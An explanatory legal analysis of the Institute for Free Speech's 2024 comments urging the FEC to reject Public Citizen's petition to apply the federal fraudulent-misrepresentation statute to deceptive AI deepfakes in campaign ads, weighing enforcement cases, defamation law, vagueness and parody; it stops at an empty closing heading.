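# The Institute for Free Speech's comments to the FEC on deceptive AI campaign ads

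## The petition, the fraud statute and the Institute's filing

In July 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the US Federal Election Commission (FEC) to make a rule stating that the federal ban on fraudulent misrepresentation covers deliberately deceptive deepfakes of opposing candidates. A deepfake is a realistic AI-generated image, recording or video of a person saying or doing something they never said or did. In comments dated 31 January 2024, the Institute for Free Speech (IFS), a nonprofit that opposes restrictions on political speech, urged the FEC to refuse. In September 2024 the FEC declined to open a rulemaking, the formal process of public notice and comment by which an agency makes binding rules. It instead issued a non-binding statement of how it interprets the existing law.

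The FEC oversees the financing of campaigns for Congress, the presidency and the vice presidency, and enforces the Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971 (FECA) in civil cases. The president appoints its six commissioners and the Senate confirms them. According to the FEC's *Leadership and structure*, no more than three commissioners may belong to one party, and any official action takes at least four votes. A full commission that splits along party lines therefore cannot act. Vacancies can also prevent it from acting. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, reported on 7 December that the FEC had lacked the necessary four members for 19 months, and that the Senate expected to vote that evening on two nominees who would restore a quorum.

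Public Citizen, which Ralph Nader founded in 1971, campaigns for consumer rights and tighter rules on money in politics. IFS usually takes the opposite side on campaign finance. Its chairman, Bradley Smith, held a Republican seat on the FEC from 2000 to 2005, chaired it in 2004, and later founded the organization that became IFS. Eric Wang, an election lawyer and senior fellow, signed the comments with Smith. He had earlier been counsel to Caroline Hunter, a Republican commissioner. Smith and Wang drew much of their case from the FEC's own enforcement record.

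### What section 30124 forbids

The provision in dispute is section 30124 of FECA, titled *Fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority* (2021) in the United States Code. Congress enacted what is now part (a) in 1976 and added part (b) in 2002.

Part (a) applies only to candidates for federal office, their employees and their agents. They may not "fraudulently misrepresent" themselves, or any group they control, as speaking, writing or acting in some other way "for or on behalf of" another candidate, a political party, or the staff or agents of either. The misrepresentation must also be "on a matter which is damaging" to the candidate or party they claim to represent. They also may not willfully and knowingly take part in any scheme to do this.

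When the FEC updated its rules after the 2002 amendment, it published an explanation in the Federal Register (2002). Its example of a violation of part (a) is a candidate who sends out letters containing statements that damage an opponent and fraudulently attributes them to that opponent. The FEC said "damaging" includes communications meant to suppress votes for the candidate or party being impersonated. It presumes harm from the nature of the communication, so nobody has to prove a financial loss, and the violation stands even if the victim wins the election. Unlike common-law fraud, the offense gives the victim no private claim for damages, and the FEC need not show that any voter relied on the lie.

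Part (b) forbids anyone to pose as acting for a candidate or party in order to solicit contributions or donations, whether or not the pretense damages anybody. IFS gave the example of a "scam PAC", a political committee that claims to act for a candidate, raises money on that claim and spends all of it on enriching its operators. The false claim to act for the candidate is essential. Two commissioners wrote in a 2021 enforcement case that a lie about how the money will be used is not enough, and Sean Cooksey, then the FEC's chairman, later adopted that passage in his *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey* (2024).

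Congress added part (b) because the FEC had asked for it. In its 2002 explanation in the Federal Register, the agency said it had been unable to act against people who raised money by pretending to represent a candidate but had no tie to any candidate, and that it had recommended an amendment in its annual reports for 1997 to 2000. This is relevant to the later argument over deepfakes because the FEC had treated the restriction of part (a) to candidates and their agents as something only Congress could change.

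The matching regulation, 11 CFR 110.16 in the Code of Federal Regulations, repeats the statute almost word for word. The FEC wrote in *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024) that it "essentially mirrors the statutory text". The regulation does not define misrepresentation or mention doctored pictures or sound. A campaign lawyer who wanted to know in 2023 whether a deepfake of an opponent broke the law had to rely on the statute, the 2002 explanation and a small number of past cases.

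### From the first petition to the comment period

Anyone may petition the FEC for a rule. The agency ordinarily publishes a notice that the petition is available and invites comments on it. It considers the merits only after the comment period closes, and then decides whether to open a rulemaking. A vote to publish the notice therefore commits the commissioners to very little, which is partly why what happened to Public Citizen's first petition drew attention.

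That attempt was Public Citizen's three-page letter of 16 May 2023, *Petition for Rulemaking to Clarify that the Law Against "Fraudulent Misrepresentation"* (2023). Public Citizen quoted section 30124 in full and asked the FEC to specify "in regulation or guidance" that the section applies to deliberately false AI-generated content in campaign ads. On 22 June the commissioners split 3-3 on whether to seek comment, which left the proposal one vote short. Gersony (2023) reported in *FEC says it doesn't have authority to regulate AI content* that the vote followed party lines.

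Allen Dickerson, a Republican commissioner, objected that the FEC has jurisdiction only over campaigns that fraudulently claim to act for another candidate or party, and that Congress would have to expand that jurisdiction. Opponents also objected that Public Citizen had cited the statute but not the regulation it wanted to amend. Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat who had voted to go ahead, replied that public comments often address questions of jurisdiction. Her answer has some force at this stage, because doubt about legal authority is a good reason to reject a rule but a weaker reason to refuse to hear arguments about that authority.

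Public Citizen refiled three weeks later with a second petition, dated 13 July 2023 and published on its website as *Petition for Rulemaking to Clarify that the Law Against "Fraudulent Misrepresentation"* (2023). The petition called the June refusal "highly irregular" and addressed both objections. It corrected the drafting fault by naming 11 CFR 110.16(a) as the text to amend. To answer the objection about authority, Public Citizen attached two earlier statements by FEC commissioners about section 30124 to show that the agency already considered itself responsible for enforcing the provision. Some 50 Democratic members of Congress, led by Representative Adam Schiff, also wrote to the FEC in support.

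On 10 August the commissioners voted unanimously to seek comment, though Dickerson had not changed his mind. Swenson (2023), in *FEC moves toward potentially regulating AI deepfakes in campaign ads*, quoted his remark that there was "absolutely nothing special about deepfakes" for this purpose. He reasoned that if the FEC could punish them, it could also punish other doctored media and other lies in campaign ads. The FEC's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2023), appeared in the Federal Register on 16 August under docket number REG 2023-02 and gave the public 60 days to comment.

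The FEC received more than 2,000 comments. According to Cooksey, commenters included members of Congress, party committees, individual citizens and advocacy groups across the political spectrum. The Brennan Center for Justice and the Campaign Legal Center, two groups that favor stricter election rules, supported the petition. The Republican National Committee, the law firm Holtzman Vogel and a law clinic at George Mason University questioned whether the FEC had the authority to make such a rule or whether the First Amendment would allow it.

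### The rule that Public Citizen sought

Public Citizen asked the FEC to state, in guidance and in an amended 11 CFR 110.16(a), that the law's existing restrictions and penalties apply when a candidate or a candidate's agent uses deliberately false AI content to "fraudulently misrepresent other candidates or political parties". The amended rule would have covered campaign ads "or other communications", a phrase missing from the first petition. It would have created no new penalty.

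Section 30124(a) forbids a candidate to misrepresent *himself* as acting for someone else, whereas the requested wording covers misrepresenting *other candidates*. Public Citizen argued that the statute still applies because a campaign that attributes fabricated words to an opponent speaks "for" that opponent and hides the fact that the campaign is the true speaker. The petitioners and IFS disagreed mainly over whether the statute supports that reading.

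Public Citizen set three limits on the rule, none of which had appeared in the first petition:

- It would reach deepfakes and similar communications only. A campaign could go on using AI to draft a speech or to illustrate an ad.
- It would exempt parody, where a candidate appears to say or do something invented but the purpose and effect are not to deceive voters.
- It would impose no liability where a sufficiently prominent notice told viewers that AI had generated the content and that the events shown were fictitious.

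The last limit made the proposal much milder than a ban, since a campaign could have broadcast any deepfake that carried an adequate AI disclosure. Lisa Gilbert, Public Citizen's executive vice president, told Swenson that the FEC could decide where and for how long the disclosure must appear. In April 2023, the Republican National Committee had released an ad made entirely of AI-generated images of a second Biden term, with a disclosure in print so small that many viewers missed it.

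Public Citizen offered two examples as evidence that the problem had arrived. In Chicago's 2023 mayoral election, a Twitter account posing as a news outlet posted audio in which a candidate seemed to condone police brutality, and the candidate complained that someone had cloned his voice with AI. Public Citizen later identified him as Paul Vallas, who lost the race. In the Republican presidential primary, the campaign of Florida governor Ron DeSantis circulated an attack ad in June 2023 that contained AI-generated images of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the infectious disease expert.

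Section 30124(a) binds only candidates for federal office and the people who work for them, so it could not have applied to a fake in a city election like Chicago's, whoever made it. The Chicago case does show that the technology worked and that somebody was willing to use it. The DeSantis images are the better test of Public Citizen's theory, because a federal candidate's own campaign published them to hurt another candidate.

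Even on that theory, Gilbert acknowledged to Swenson, the rule would not bind outside groups. These include super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate. Never Back Down, a super PAC supporting DeSantis, had just released an ad with an AI clone of Trump's voice, and the rule would not have applied to it. The rule also would not have applied to a private citizen who made and posted a fake.

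Public Citizen worried most about timing. It imagined a "blockbuster" video, perhaps of a candidate taking a bribe, that spread across social media shortly before an election while voters had no way to tell it was false. In July 2023 the group conceded that careful examination could still generally expose a deepfake, but it expected this to become difficult, and perhaps nearly impossible for an average person, as the technology improved.

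### The Institute's late comments

IFS sent its eight-page letter on 31 January 2024, three and a half months after the comment period closed on 16 October 2023, and asked the FEC to accept it anyway. Smith and Wang justified the delay by pointing to uses of generative AI in the presidential campaign that had come to light since October. We Deserve Better, a super PAC supporting the Democratic candidate Dean Phillips, had released an online chatbot that imitated him and answered voters' questions about his positions. Voters had also received robocalls in which a synthetic version of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary on 23 January.

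IFS used these two events as examples of cases in which it thought the FEC would be unable to decide whether a fake had damaged the candidate it depicted. Supporters of regulation might have cited the same events, especially the robocalls, as proof that the FEC should hurry. Cooksey seems to have considered IFS's letter despite its lateness, since he quoted it when he explained his vote against a rulemaking.

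IFS based its opposition on two arguments. The first was that FECA gives the FEC no authority over the fakes Public Citizen had described, because false and harmful depictions of a candidate fall under defamation law, which courts apply. The second was that a rule that depends on whether a fake is "damaging" would be unconstitutionally vague and subjective.

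## Whether the FEC had authority over fakes of an opponent

Whether the FEC could make the rule depended on how to read part (a) of section 30124, which forbids a candidate to misrepresent himself as speaking "for or on behalf of" a rival. A forged letter fits those words because the forger both pretends to be the opponent and invents what the opponent says. With a deepfake, a campaign can invent what its opponent says but broadcast the video under its own name. Public Citizen held that such a campaign has still misrepresented itself, while IFS held that it has misrepresented only its opponent, which part (a) does not forbid.

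### Public Citizen's reading

Public Citizen's claim that a campaign speaks "for" the opponent it fakes depends on viewers being wrong about who is speaking. Its petition, *Second Submission* (2023), also treats the conduct as fraudulent, because the opponent never said the words and the campaign wants the public to think the opponent did.

An obvious objection is that most campaign ads name their sponsor. Federal law requires a source disclaimer, which says who paid for or approved the ad, so a viewer who reads it knows which campaign is responsible. In a comment filed on 11 October, Public Citizen (2023) answered this objection with a test from Lee Goodman, a former Republican commissioner. Goodman had argued in a 2018 policy statement that an accurate source disclaimer creates a strong presumption against misrepresentation, and that the presumption fails only if the message explicitly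 contradicts the disclaimer.

Public Citizen contended that a deepfake contradicts its disclaimer in this way. If Candidate Jones hands out a leaflet claiming that Candidate Smith believes the sun revolves around the earth, readers know the claim is Jones's, and Smith can correct it. If Jones instead posts a deepfake of Smith saying so, viewers still think the words are Smith's, even with Jones's name on the post. Only a notice that the video is a deepfake would correct that impression.

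Section 30124 is plainly not a general ban on lying, and the same example shows how the proposed rule differs from one. The FEC would have asked whether Jones had fabricated Smith's speech and passed it off as real, without having to decide whether Jones described Smith's views fairly.

The statutory phrase "for or on behalf of" gives this reading some support. If "on behalf of" already covers someone who claims another person's authority, "for" may cover someone who merely speaks in that person's place. The FEC's 2002 example of a violation, the falsely attributed letter, also fits. But such a letter misleads readers about who sent it as well as what the supposed sender said, so the example does not show which deception the FEC considered essential.

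Other commenters agreed that existing law gave the FEC at least some of the authority it needed. The Brennan Center (2023) argued that FECA authorizes the FEC to address important aspects of the problem, and called for new rules on AI impersonation in rivals' ads and in third parties' fundraising appeals. It acknowledged that comprehensive regulation would probably need an act of Congress. The League of Women Voters (2023) endorsed the petition on behalf of 500,000 members and supporters.

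### The Institute's reading

The Institute for Free Speech read part (a) as a ban on impersonating a campaign. Its example was an ad that Candidate Smith's campaign presents as coming from Candidate Jones's campaign in order to damage Jones. On this reading, the statute would not cover an ad that shows a fake Jones but openly comes from Smith, even if the ad is false and vicious, because Smith has not lied about who is speaking.

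The text of section 30124 supports IFS in two ways. It bars a candidate from misrepresenting "himself", and its title refers to "campaign authority". Cooksey cited *United States v. Prall* (2019), in which a federal court in Texas held that the section governs misrepresentation of campaign authority and not fraud in general. But *Prall* and *FEC v. Novacek* (2010), the other case he discussed at length, both arose from fundraising, so neither court had to decide whether a candidate who fabricates an opponent's speech has misrepresented himself.

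IFS also complained that Public Citizen had not identified which part of section 30124 supported its rule. That is wrong in substance. The petition's central passage does not name part (a), but it quotes part (a)'s words, including the requirement of damage, which part (b) lacks. The petition then asks the FEC to amend 11 CFR 110.16(a), the regulation that implements part (a). Public Citizen's October comment, filed more than three months before IFS wrote, named paragraph (a).

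IFS had a stronger argument about the two commissioners' statements attached to the petition. Both arose from disputes over part (b). Goodman wrote his in a case about soliciting contributions, and the 2021 statement by Dickerson and fellow commissioner James Trainor concerned a committee accused of raising money by posing as an agent of the congressional candidate Bill Huizenga. Goodman also discussed several part (a) cases, which IFS did not mention. Even so, the attachments show only that the FEC enforces section 30124, which nobody denied. Goodman's respect for source disclaimers supports IFS on the point in dispute.

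Cooksey adopted the narrow reading when he voted against a rulemaking in September 2024. He reasoned that Congress lets the FEC make rules only as "necessary to carry out" FECA, so no rule can extend part (a) beyond its terms. Bills then before Congress would have prohibited deceptive AI content in campaigns or required the FEC to regulate it, and Cooksey took them as evidence that the FEC did not yet have the power.

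The pending bills are weak evidence that the FEC lacked authority. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, for instance, would have bound any person who knowingly distributed such content, while part (a) binds only candidates and their agents under any reading. Its sponsors would therefore have needed a new law even if Public Citizen were right.

Cooksey accepted that section 30124 applies to AI as it does to any other medium. A campaign that used AI to counterfeit its opponent's own ads would already be breaking the law. The remaining dispute is about fakes that do not pretend to come from the opponent's campaign.

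### What the enforcement cases decided

The FEC has seldom applied part (a). Of its numbered enforcement cases, called Matters Under Review (MURs), the one most like a deepfake case is about a postcard.

In October 1992 the National Republican Congressional Committee (NRCC) mailed the card to voters in Idaho's first district on behalf of Rachel Gilbert, who was running against Representative Larry LaRocco. The NRCC wrote it as if LaRocco were telling supporters that he had voted to borrow $400 billion more and had spent $141,000 of their taxes on mail about the good job he was doing. His name appeared at the bottom in large, bold type. LaRocco for Congress (1992) complained to the FEC of "a fabrication and forgery".

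In its analysis, the FEC said that the NRCC and the Gilbert campaign "represent themselves as their opponents", which is close to the first half of Public Citizen's later argument. But a violation also requires fraud, which requires an intent to deceive. The card named the NRCC in its return address, postal permit and source disclaimer, and the disclaimer also said that Gilbert's campaign had authorized the card. The FEC inferred that the senders meant to reveal themselves as the source.

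On 20 July 1993 the commissioners voted 6-0 that there was no reason to believe the senders had violated the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation, even though the NRCC had printed the disclaimer upside down and in tiny type. The FEC must find "reason to believe" before it investigates. The commissioners voted 4-2 that there was reason to believe the printing violated the separate rule on disclaimers, but they sent only a letter of admonishment.

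IFS misprints this case's number as MUR 3960. It is MUR 3690 in both the case file and Cooksey's statement.

Public Citizen can cite the case as an example of a campaign representing itself as its opponent in the text of a message while its own name appears elsewhere on the same card, and IFS can cite the outcome. Later commissioners have also stressed that the postcard was satirical. The NRCC did argue that it was satire, but the FEC's written analysis relied on the disclosure of the source.

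A source disclaimer did not protect the campaign of Gloria Matta Tuchman, a Republican candidate for Congress in California (MUR 5089). In August 2000, the campaign mailed a letter that appeared to come from the "Orange County Democrats" and attacked her opponent, Loretta Sanchez, for planning a fundraiser at the Playboy Mansion. That name appeared on the letterhead and front of the envelope, while the campaign identified itself only in small print on the back flap.

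The FEC's general counsel thought that was enough to defeat the charge. The commissioners disagreed in a 4-2 vote in February 2004. In their *Statement of Reasons*, Weintraub, McDonald and colleagues explained that a source disclaimer usually negates an intent to deceive, but only if it is effective. A typical reader would probably have overlooked this one. The FEC's *Certification for MUR 5089* (2004) lists Bradley Smith, who later signed the IFS comments, as one of the two dissenters.

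The finding had no practical consequence for the campaign because the commissioners voted 6-0 to take no further action, according to the Federal Election Commission's *MUR #5089*. The majority cited the age of the case, the respondents' apparent departure from federal politics, and the likelihood that some people had read earlier decisions as protecting anyone who used any disclaimer at all.

The Tuchman letter supports Public Citizen on one point, that a notice nobody is likely to see does not cure a deception. It does not help determine what "speaking for" means, because the campaign lied about who sent the letter, which is impersonation on either reading, and attributed no statement to Sanchez.

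The clearest support for IFS's reading is MUR 6578, a case involving Doug LaMalfa's campaign committee and a website that damaged a rival candidate named Aanestad. In the 2014 analysis that Cooksey quoted, the FEC reasoned that the website could violate part (a) only by misrepresenting that Aanestad was its source, and that the website contained "no such suggestion". The FEC therefore looked for a lie about the source and did not consider damage to the target enough. Its reasoning does not depend on a disclaimer. However, the quoted passage does not address invented speech attributed to Aanestad, so it does not fully answer Public Citizen's argument.

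The cases show why a clear source disclaimer has usually defeated a charge. Part (a) concerns identity, and a disclaimer tells the audience who is responsible. The disclaimer is also evidence that the sender was not trying to hide, which makes fraudulent intent hard to prove. According to Cooksey's summary of the FEC's practice, communications that distort "or even fabricate" an opponent's statements are generally lawful if they carry a proper source disclaimer.

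His condition is hard to reconcile with his conclusion that a deepfake of an opponent goes well beyond the statute's terms. If fabricated speech were entirely outside part (a), it would not matter, for this purpose, whether the ad had a disclaimer. The FEC's past practice therefore supports IFS's position strongly when the sponsor is clear, but much less strongly when the sponsor is hidden.

### Whether defamation law is the right remedy

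IFS argued that the fakes described in the petition belong to defamation law. A statement is defamatory if it is false and tends to lower a person's standing in the community, which IFS took here to mean the electorate. It cited *Tharpe v. Lawidjaja*, a 2014 federal case in Virginia about images altered with Photoshop, and saw no material difference between Photoshop and generative AI. A candidate who sues must also prove actual malice, meaning the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. IFS thought people who knowingly fabricate a depiction of a candidate might well meet this standard.

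The Institute for Free Speech (IFS) acknowledged that courts had decided little about AI fakes, and nothing yet about fakes of candidates, but argued that courts should decide these cases. The FEC judges the content of political speech only for campaign finance purposes, such as determining whether an ad expressly advocates a candidate's election or defeat. It has no experience with defamation, and IFS warned that an agency still learning how to judge it would end up punishing or deterring lawful speech.

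IFS added that campaigns already understand this division of labor. The target of a false ad sends a cease-and-desist letter to the sponsor and the broadcasters, and a more determined candidate sues. Events in 2026 partly support this. *The AI deepfake election is starting to get litigious* (Walker, 2026) reported that candidates were answering deepfakes with warning letters and complaints under state law. Lawyers for Rebecca Cooke, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Wisconsin, sent a warning letter to her opponent, Representative Derrick Van Orden, after he posted an AI-generated likeness of her saying that she wanted to take advantage of "as much corruption as possible". He replied publicly with an AI-generated duck yelling "cease and desist".

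IFS's appeal to defamation law is a weaker legal argument than IFS supposed, because one act can break two laws. A forged letter in an opponent's name violates part (a) on everyone's reading, and it may also be defamatory. The existence of a defamation claim therefore cannot show that part (a) does not apply, which depends on the wording of part (a) itself.

Supporters of a rule can also reply that a defamation suit comes too late. Public Citizen's main fear was a convincing fake released just before an election, and damages do not restore a defeated candidate's lost votes. IFS cited two suits as examples of the proper remedy. One, against the Nebraska Republican Party, was being returned to a lower court in January 2024. The other ended in a $150,000 settlement.

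The candidate must also prove actual malice, which depends on what the speaker knew. This is easier than in most political cases if the candidate can identify the maker of the fake, who knows that it is fake. It is harder against a campaign that says it passed on a video it believed to be genuine. Public Citizen would have excused such a campaign only if it had taken reasonable care, but under the actual malice standard, carelessness alone is not enough for liability.

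The complaint about delay would be stronger if the FEC worked quickly. It took more than eight months to reject the charge over the Idaho postcard. It made its finding on the Tuchman letter three and a half years after the campaign mailed it. The FEC penalized nobody in either case. A rule would probably have helped mainly by deterring campaigns, because their lawyers would have advised them not to release an unlabeled fake.

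A clear advantage of defamation law is that it applies to everyone, including outside groups. In its October comment, Public Citizen again conceded that its rule would not cover those groups, but maintained that the rule was still worthwhile because many of the abuses so far had come from candidates and their agents. Cooksey quoted the concession in arguing against the petition. The limit is a fair reason to doubt how much good the rule would have done, but it is little help in interpreting part (a), since the same limit applies to forged letters.

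### The two readings applied to the Paxton ad

An ad in Texas's 2026 Senate race closely tests the two readings. Asch (2026), in *Ken Paxton put out an AI-generated attack ad*, reported on 11 September that Paxton, the state's attorney general and the Republican nominee, had released the ad against James Talarico, his Democratic opponent. The Advocate's *Ken Paxton’s new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake* (2026) describes it as a "fictional sermon" that distorted Talarico's real support for LGBTQ+ equality. Walker noted that the ad combined real and inaccurate statements by Talarico. It carried Paxton's approval and, in small print, an AI disclosure. The FEC had no quorum when the ad appeared and could not have ruled on it, so what follows is only analysis.

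Some elements of part (a) are straightforward. Paxton was a candidate for federal office, so the provision bound him and his campaign. The ad attacked Talarico, and both sides can assume for the sake of argument that its subject was damaging to him.

Under Public Citizen's reading, Paxton misrepresented himself as speaking for Talarico because his campaign made up words and had a synthetic Talarico deliver them. The ad's genuine statements would not excuse the invented ones. The IFS reading leads to the opposite conclusion because the ad told viewers that it came from Paxton.

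The remaining element is fraud. Public Citizen would look at the AI disclosure, whose small print might well fall short of the prominent notice the group wanted, much as the small print on the Tuchman envelope failed to identify the sender. IFS would look at Paxton's approval and find no attempt to hide the source. The ad is therefore probably illegal on Public Citizen's reading and lawful on IFS's. The FEC's past decisions favor IFS here. If an upside-down disclaimer in tiny type was enough to defeat the charge over the Idaho postcard, an open statement of approval should be too. Public Citizen's best answer is that a realistic video can persuade people in a way a jokey postcard cannot, so viewers still believe in the words after they learn who paid for the ad.

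If Paxton's campaign had released the same video without his statement of approval or any other sign of its source, it would have violated the disclaimer requirement, whatever part (a) means. Public Citizen's case under part (a) would also be stronger, because the presumption Goodman described would disappear, leaving only the small AI disclosure to warn viewers.

IFS's answer would depend on what viewers took the video to be. If it looked like an ad from Talarico's campaign, Paxton would have impersonated that campaign and broken the law under both readings. If it looked like a sermon recording posted by a third party, IFS could still argue, with support from the LaMalfa analysis, that nobody had claimed to act with Talarico's authority. But Goodman observed that the FEC has found less explicit misrepresentations sufficient when an adequate disclaimer is missing, although the case he cited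 concerned fundraising. Cooksey's assurance that fabricated statements are generally lawful also would not cover an anonymous fake like this, because he made it conditional on a proper disclaimer. None of the three enforcement cases settles how the FEC should treat such a fake.

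## Whether the rule would have been too vague or restricted protected speech

IFS's second argument was that a rule against "damaging" deepfakes would leave campaigns unsure what it prohibited. This objection would matter even if part (a) did cover invented speech. A law is unconstitutionally vague when ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. Courts worry most about vagueness in laws that restrict speech, because speakers who are unsure what is allowed tend to stay silent.

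### "Damaging" and the Supreme Court's tests

Congress put the word "damaging" in part (a), so Smith and Wang could hardly object to the word alone. In their letter to the FEC, they accepted that it causes limited trouble when the speaker must also have impersonated a candidate or party. A campaign that doesn't pose as anyone else doesn't have to consider whether its message is damaging. Under Public Citizen's reading, a campaign would have to consider this for any AI fake of an opponent, even one that openly named its sponsor. Smith and Wang added that the FEC had resolved its part (a) cases on other grounds and had never had to decide what counts as damage.

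The Institute considered "damaging" even looser than the PASO standard, which covers communications that promote, attack, support or oppose a candidate. It wrote that an ad presumably has to use explicit language to meet that standard, while a picture can damage someone without using any words. The FEC had struggled even with PASO. It declined in 2010 to use the standard in its rules on coordinated ads, and it has never formally defined "promote" or "support".

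IFS's contrast between "damaging" and the PASO words ("promote," "attack," "support" and "oppose") is weaker than it looks. IFS took the word "explicit" from a footnote in *McConnell v. FEC* (2003), where the Supreme Court used it to describe the standards that the PASO words give the officials who apply them. The Court did not say that an ad must attack a candidate explicitly. It held that the PASO words were clear enough for political parties to follow, rejecting the kind of vagueness challenge that IFS expected to succeed against "damaging."

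IFS relied mainly on two other Supreme Court cases. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Court found a FECA limit on spending "relative to" a candidate too vague unless it covered only messages that expressly urge a candidate's election or defeat. A looser test would have made a speaker's liability depend on the "varied understanding" of listeners. In *FEC v. Wisconsin Right to Life* (2007), a nonprofit wanted to broadcast ads about Senate filibusters shortly before an election, when federal law barred corporations from airing ads that named a candidate. Chief Justice John Roberts, in the controlling opinion, refused to judge such ads by "amorphous considerations of intent and effect".

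IFS applied these cases to Public Citizen's examples. Neither the cloned voice in Chicago nor the images of Trump hugging Fauci explicitly attacked anyone. A viewer had to know how Republican primary voters felt about Fauci to see how the hug could harm Trump.

The speakers in *Buckley* and *Wisconsin Right to Life*, who were not accused of faking anything, needed to know in advance whether the law would treat their opinions as campaign advocacy. A campaign that fabricates a recording of its opponent, by contrast, knows that it has done so and usually knows whether it wants to fool viewers. The Supreme Court said in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) that requiring knowledge or intent can make a law less vague, and part (a) has such a requirement because it forbids only fraudulent misrepresentation.

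The 2002 explanation also tied the disputed word to messages "intended to suppress votes" for the misrepresented candidate or party, and the FEC repeated this when it rejected the petition in September 2024. Smith and Wang did not mention this definition, under which the FEC does not need to measure a fake's actual effect.

The definition is still not perfectly clear, because "suppress votes" could mean only keeping people away from the polls or could include persuading them to vote for someone else. The FEC's example of a forged letter full of damaging statements suggests the wider meaning. Under that meaning, almost any attack on a rival is damaging, so campaigns would have little doubt about what "damaging" covers, but the word would do little to narrow the rule.

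### The chatbot and the robocall

IFS offered two recent events as cases the FEC could not decide. One was the chatbot that We Deserve Better built to imitate Dean Phillips. Super PACs and the candidates they support sometimes come into conflict, as Never Back Down and the DeSantis campaign had. IFS asked whether the chatbot would be "damaging" if it misstated Phillips's positions, or if his campaign simply thought it unhelpful.

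Part (a) does not cover super PACs, so it would not have applied to the chatbot. We Deserve Better also wanted Phillips to win, so a mistake by the chatbot would not have been a deliberate attempt to damage him. The example would be a fair objection to a law that covered every speaker and every harmful error, but Public Citizen had not asked for such a law.

The fake Biden robocall, which urged people to skip the New Hampshire primary, is a harder case. The Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned the primary, and Biden had not campaigned there or put his name on the ballot. IFS therefore asked how the FEC could tell whether the call had damaged him.

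Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted arranging the calls. Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, said Kramer had paid him to make the recording. Phillips's campaign had hired Kramer to help get Phillips on the ballot in other states. Kramer said he had acted on his own, to draw attention to the dangers of AI, and the campaign denied knowing about the calls. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telephone networks, fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for falsifying caller ID information. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, had already agreed to pay $1 million. New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025.

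Part (a) did not bind Kramer if he acted alone, but the case against a rival campaign would have been strong if it had authorized the calls. Using a synthetic Biden voice to address voters is impersonation even on the IFS reading. Biden's supporters were running a successful write-in campaign for him, and discouraging them from turning out fits the FEC's definition of "damaging" almost literally. The Democratic Party's view of the primary would not change that, because the definition depends on the caller's intent, not on whether Biden's campaign wanted the votes.

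Kramer's trial gives IFS some support. His lawyers argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll and that Biden was not a candidate in it, a difficulty close to the one IFS had raised more than a year earlier. The verdict shows that an apparently obvious case of election deception can be hard to prove, but it cannot settle what "damaging" means in part (a), because the jury gave no reasons and was applying state law.

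### Parody and the AI disclosure

Public Citizen's exemptions for parody and labeled fakes did not reassure IFS. Under the petition, whether something is parody would depend on its "purpose and effect", which IFS saw as the test Roberts had rejected. IFS cited two enforcement cases to show that commissioners disagree about jokes.

In MUR 7273, a complaint accused the musician Kid Rock of failing to register as a candidate after he distributed materials for a supposed Senate campaign. He said they were a parody to promote his concerts. Three commissioners voted to dismiss the case, while the FEC's general counsel and one commissioner treated the campaign as real. MUR 7140 concerned two political committees whose names spelled "ASS PAC" and "TROLL". Two commissioners accepted that the committees were satirical. The FEC split 3-3 on whether there was reason to believe the law had been broken,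 and in February 2021 it voted 4-2 to use its discretion to dismiss the matter.

These cases show that commissioners can read the same joke differently, though neither was about a faked statement by a real candidate. Kid Rock's case was about whether he was truly running for office. The other was about fundraising, and Public Citizen attached Dickerson and Trainor's statement in that case to its petition.

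Public Citizen answered that a violation requires intent to deceive, according to The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns*. An ambiguous joke should therefore go unpunished, because the FEC could not prove that intent. This is a good answer about who would finally be liable, but it is less reassuring to a campaign that has to explain its joke to investigators during an election. IFS complained that campaign operatives routinely file frivolous complaints with the FEC.

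In a similar case in Montana in 2026, a political committee called Accountability in State Government sent mailers with doctored images of politicians holding pride flags and wearing pronoun badges. State law restricted election deepfakes but exempted satire. Jennifer Carlson, a Republican legislator shown with a flag, complained in April that the committee meant to injure her reputation. *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that the state's commissioner of political practices dismissed the complaints on 20 August because the mailers were "humorous or outlandish" enough to count as satire. The exemption protected the committee, but only after it had been under complaint for four months.

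IFS objected to the safe harbor for labeled fakes, arguing that many speakers would omit the label because they thought it spoiled their message. The FEC would then still have to judge whether their ads were damaging and whether they were parody. Public Citizen could reply that its rule did not apply to unlabeled parody, so only a campaign that wanted viewers to believe a fake would need the label. That reply is convincing for obvious jokes but less so for deadpan ones, whose makers might add a label just to be safe.

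The Institute for Free Speech's *Comments on Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024) explain its objections to AI labels more fully. Smith and another senior fellow, Gary Lawkowski, sent them to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) on 19 September 2024, the day the FEC voted on Public Citizen's petition. The FCC had proposed that radio and television stations announce when a political ad contains AI-generated content. Its definition covered depictions made with "computational technology", which could describe almost any modern ad. Smith and Lawkowski wrote that if the FCC did not mean this literally, broadcasters would have no principled way to tell which ads needed a label. They asked about obvious satire, a darkened photograph of an opponent, and a filter that removes a candidate's wrinkles.

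The Institute also objected that a spoken notice about AI, added to the source disclaimer, would leave less of a 30-second radio ad for the candidate's own words.

Most of these objections do not apply to Public Citizen's rule. A wrinkle filter is not a fraudulent misrepresentation of an opponent, and the rule would not have required a label merely because a campaign had used AI. The airtime objection does apply, at least to a campaign that chose to label a fake. Together, the two IFS filings leave regulators few options, because IFS considered a rule based on the use of AI too broad and a rule based on harm too subjective.

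IFS told the FEC that defamation is not protected speech, whether or not AI is involved, and did not claim a constitutional right to spread malicious fakes. Its preference for the defamation test weakens its complaint about subjectivity, because that test depends on context and audience just as "damaging" does. IFS's best response is that judges, unlike the FEC, are used to applying that test.

### Cooksey's separate First Amendment argument

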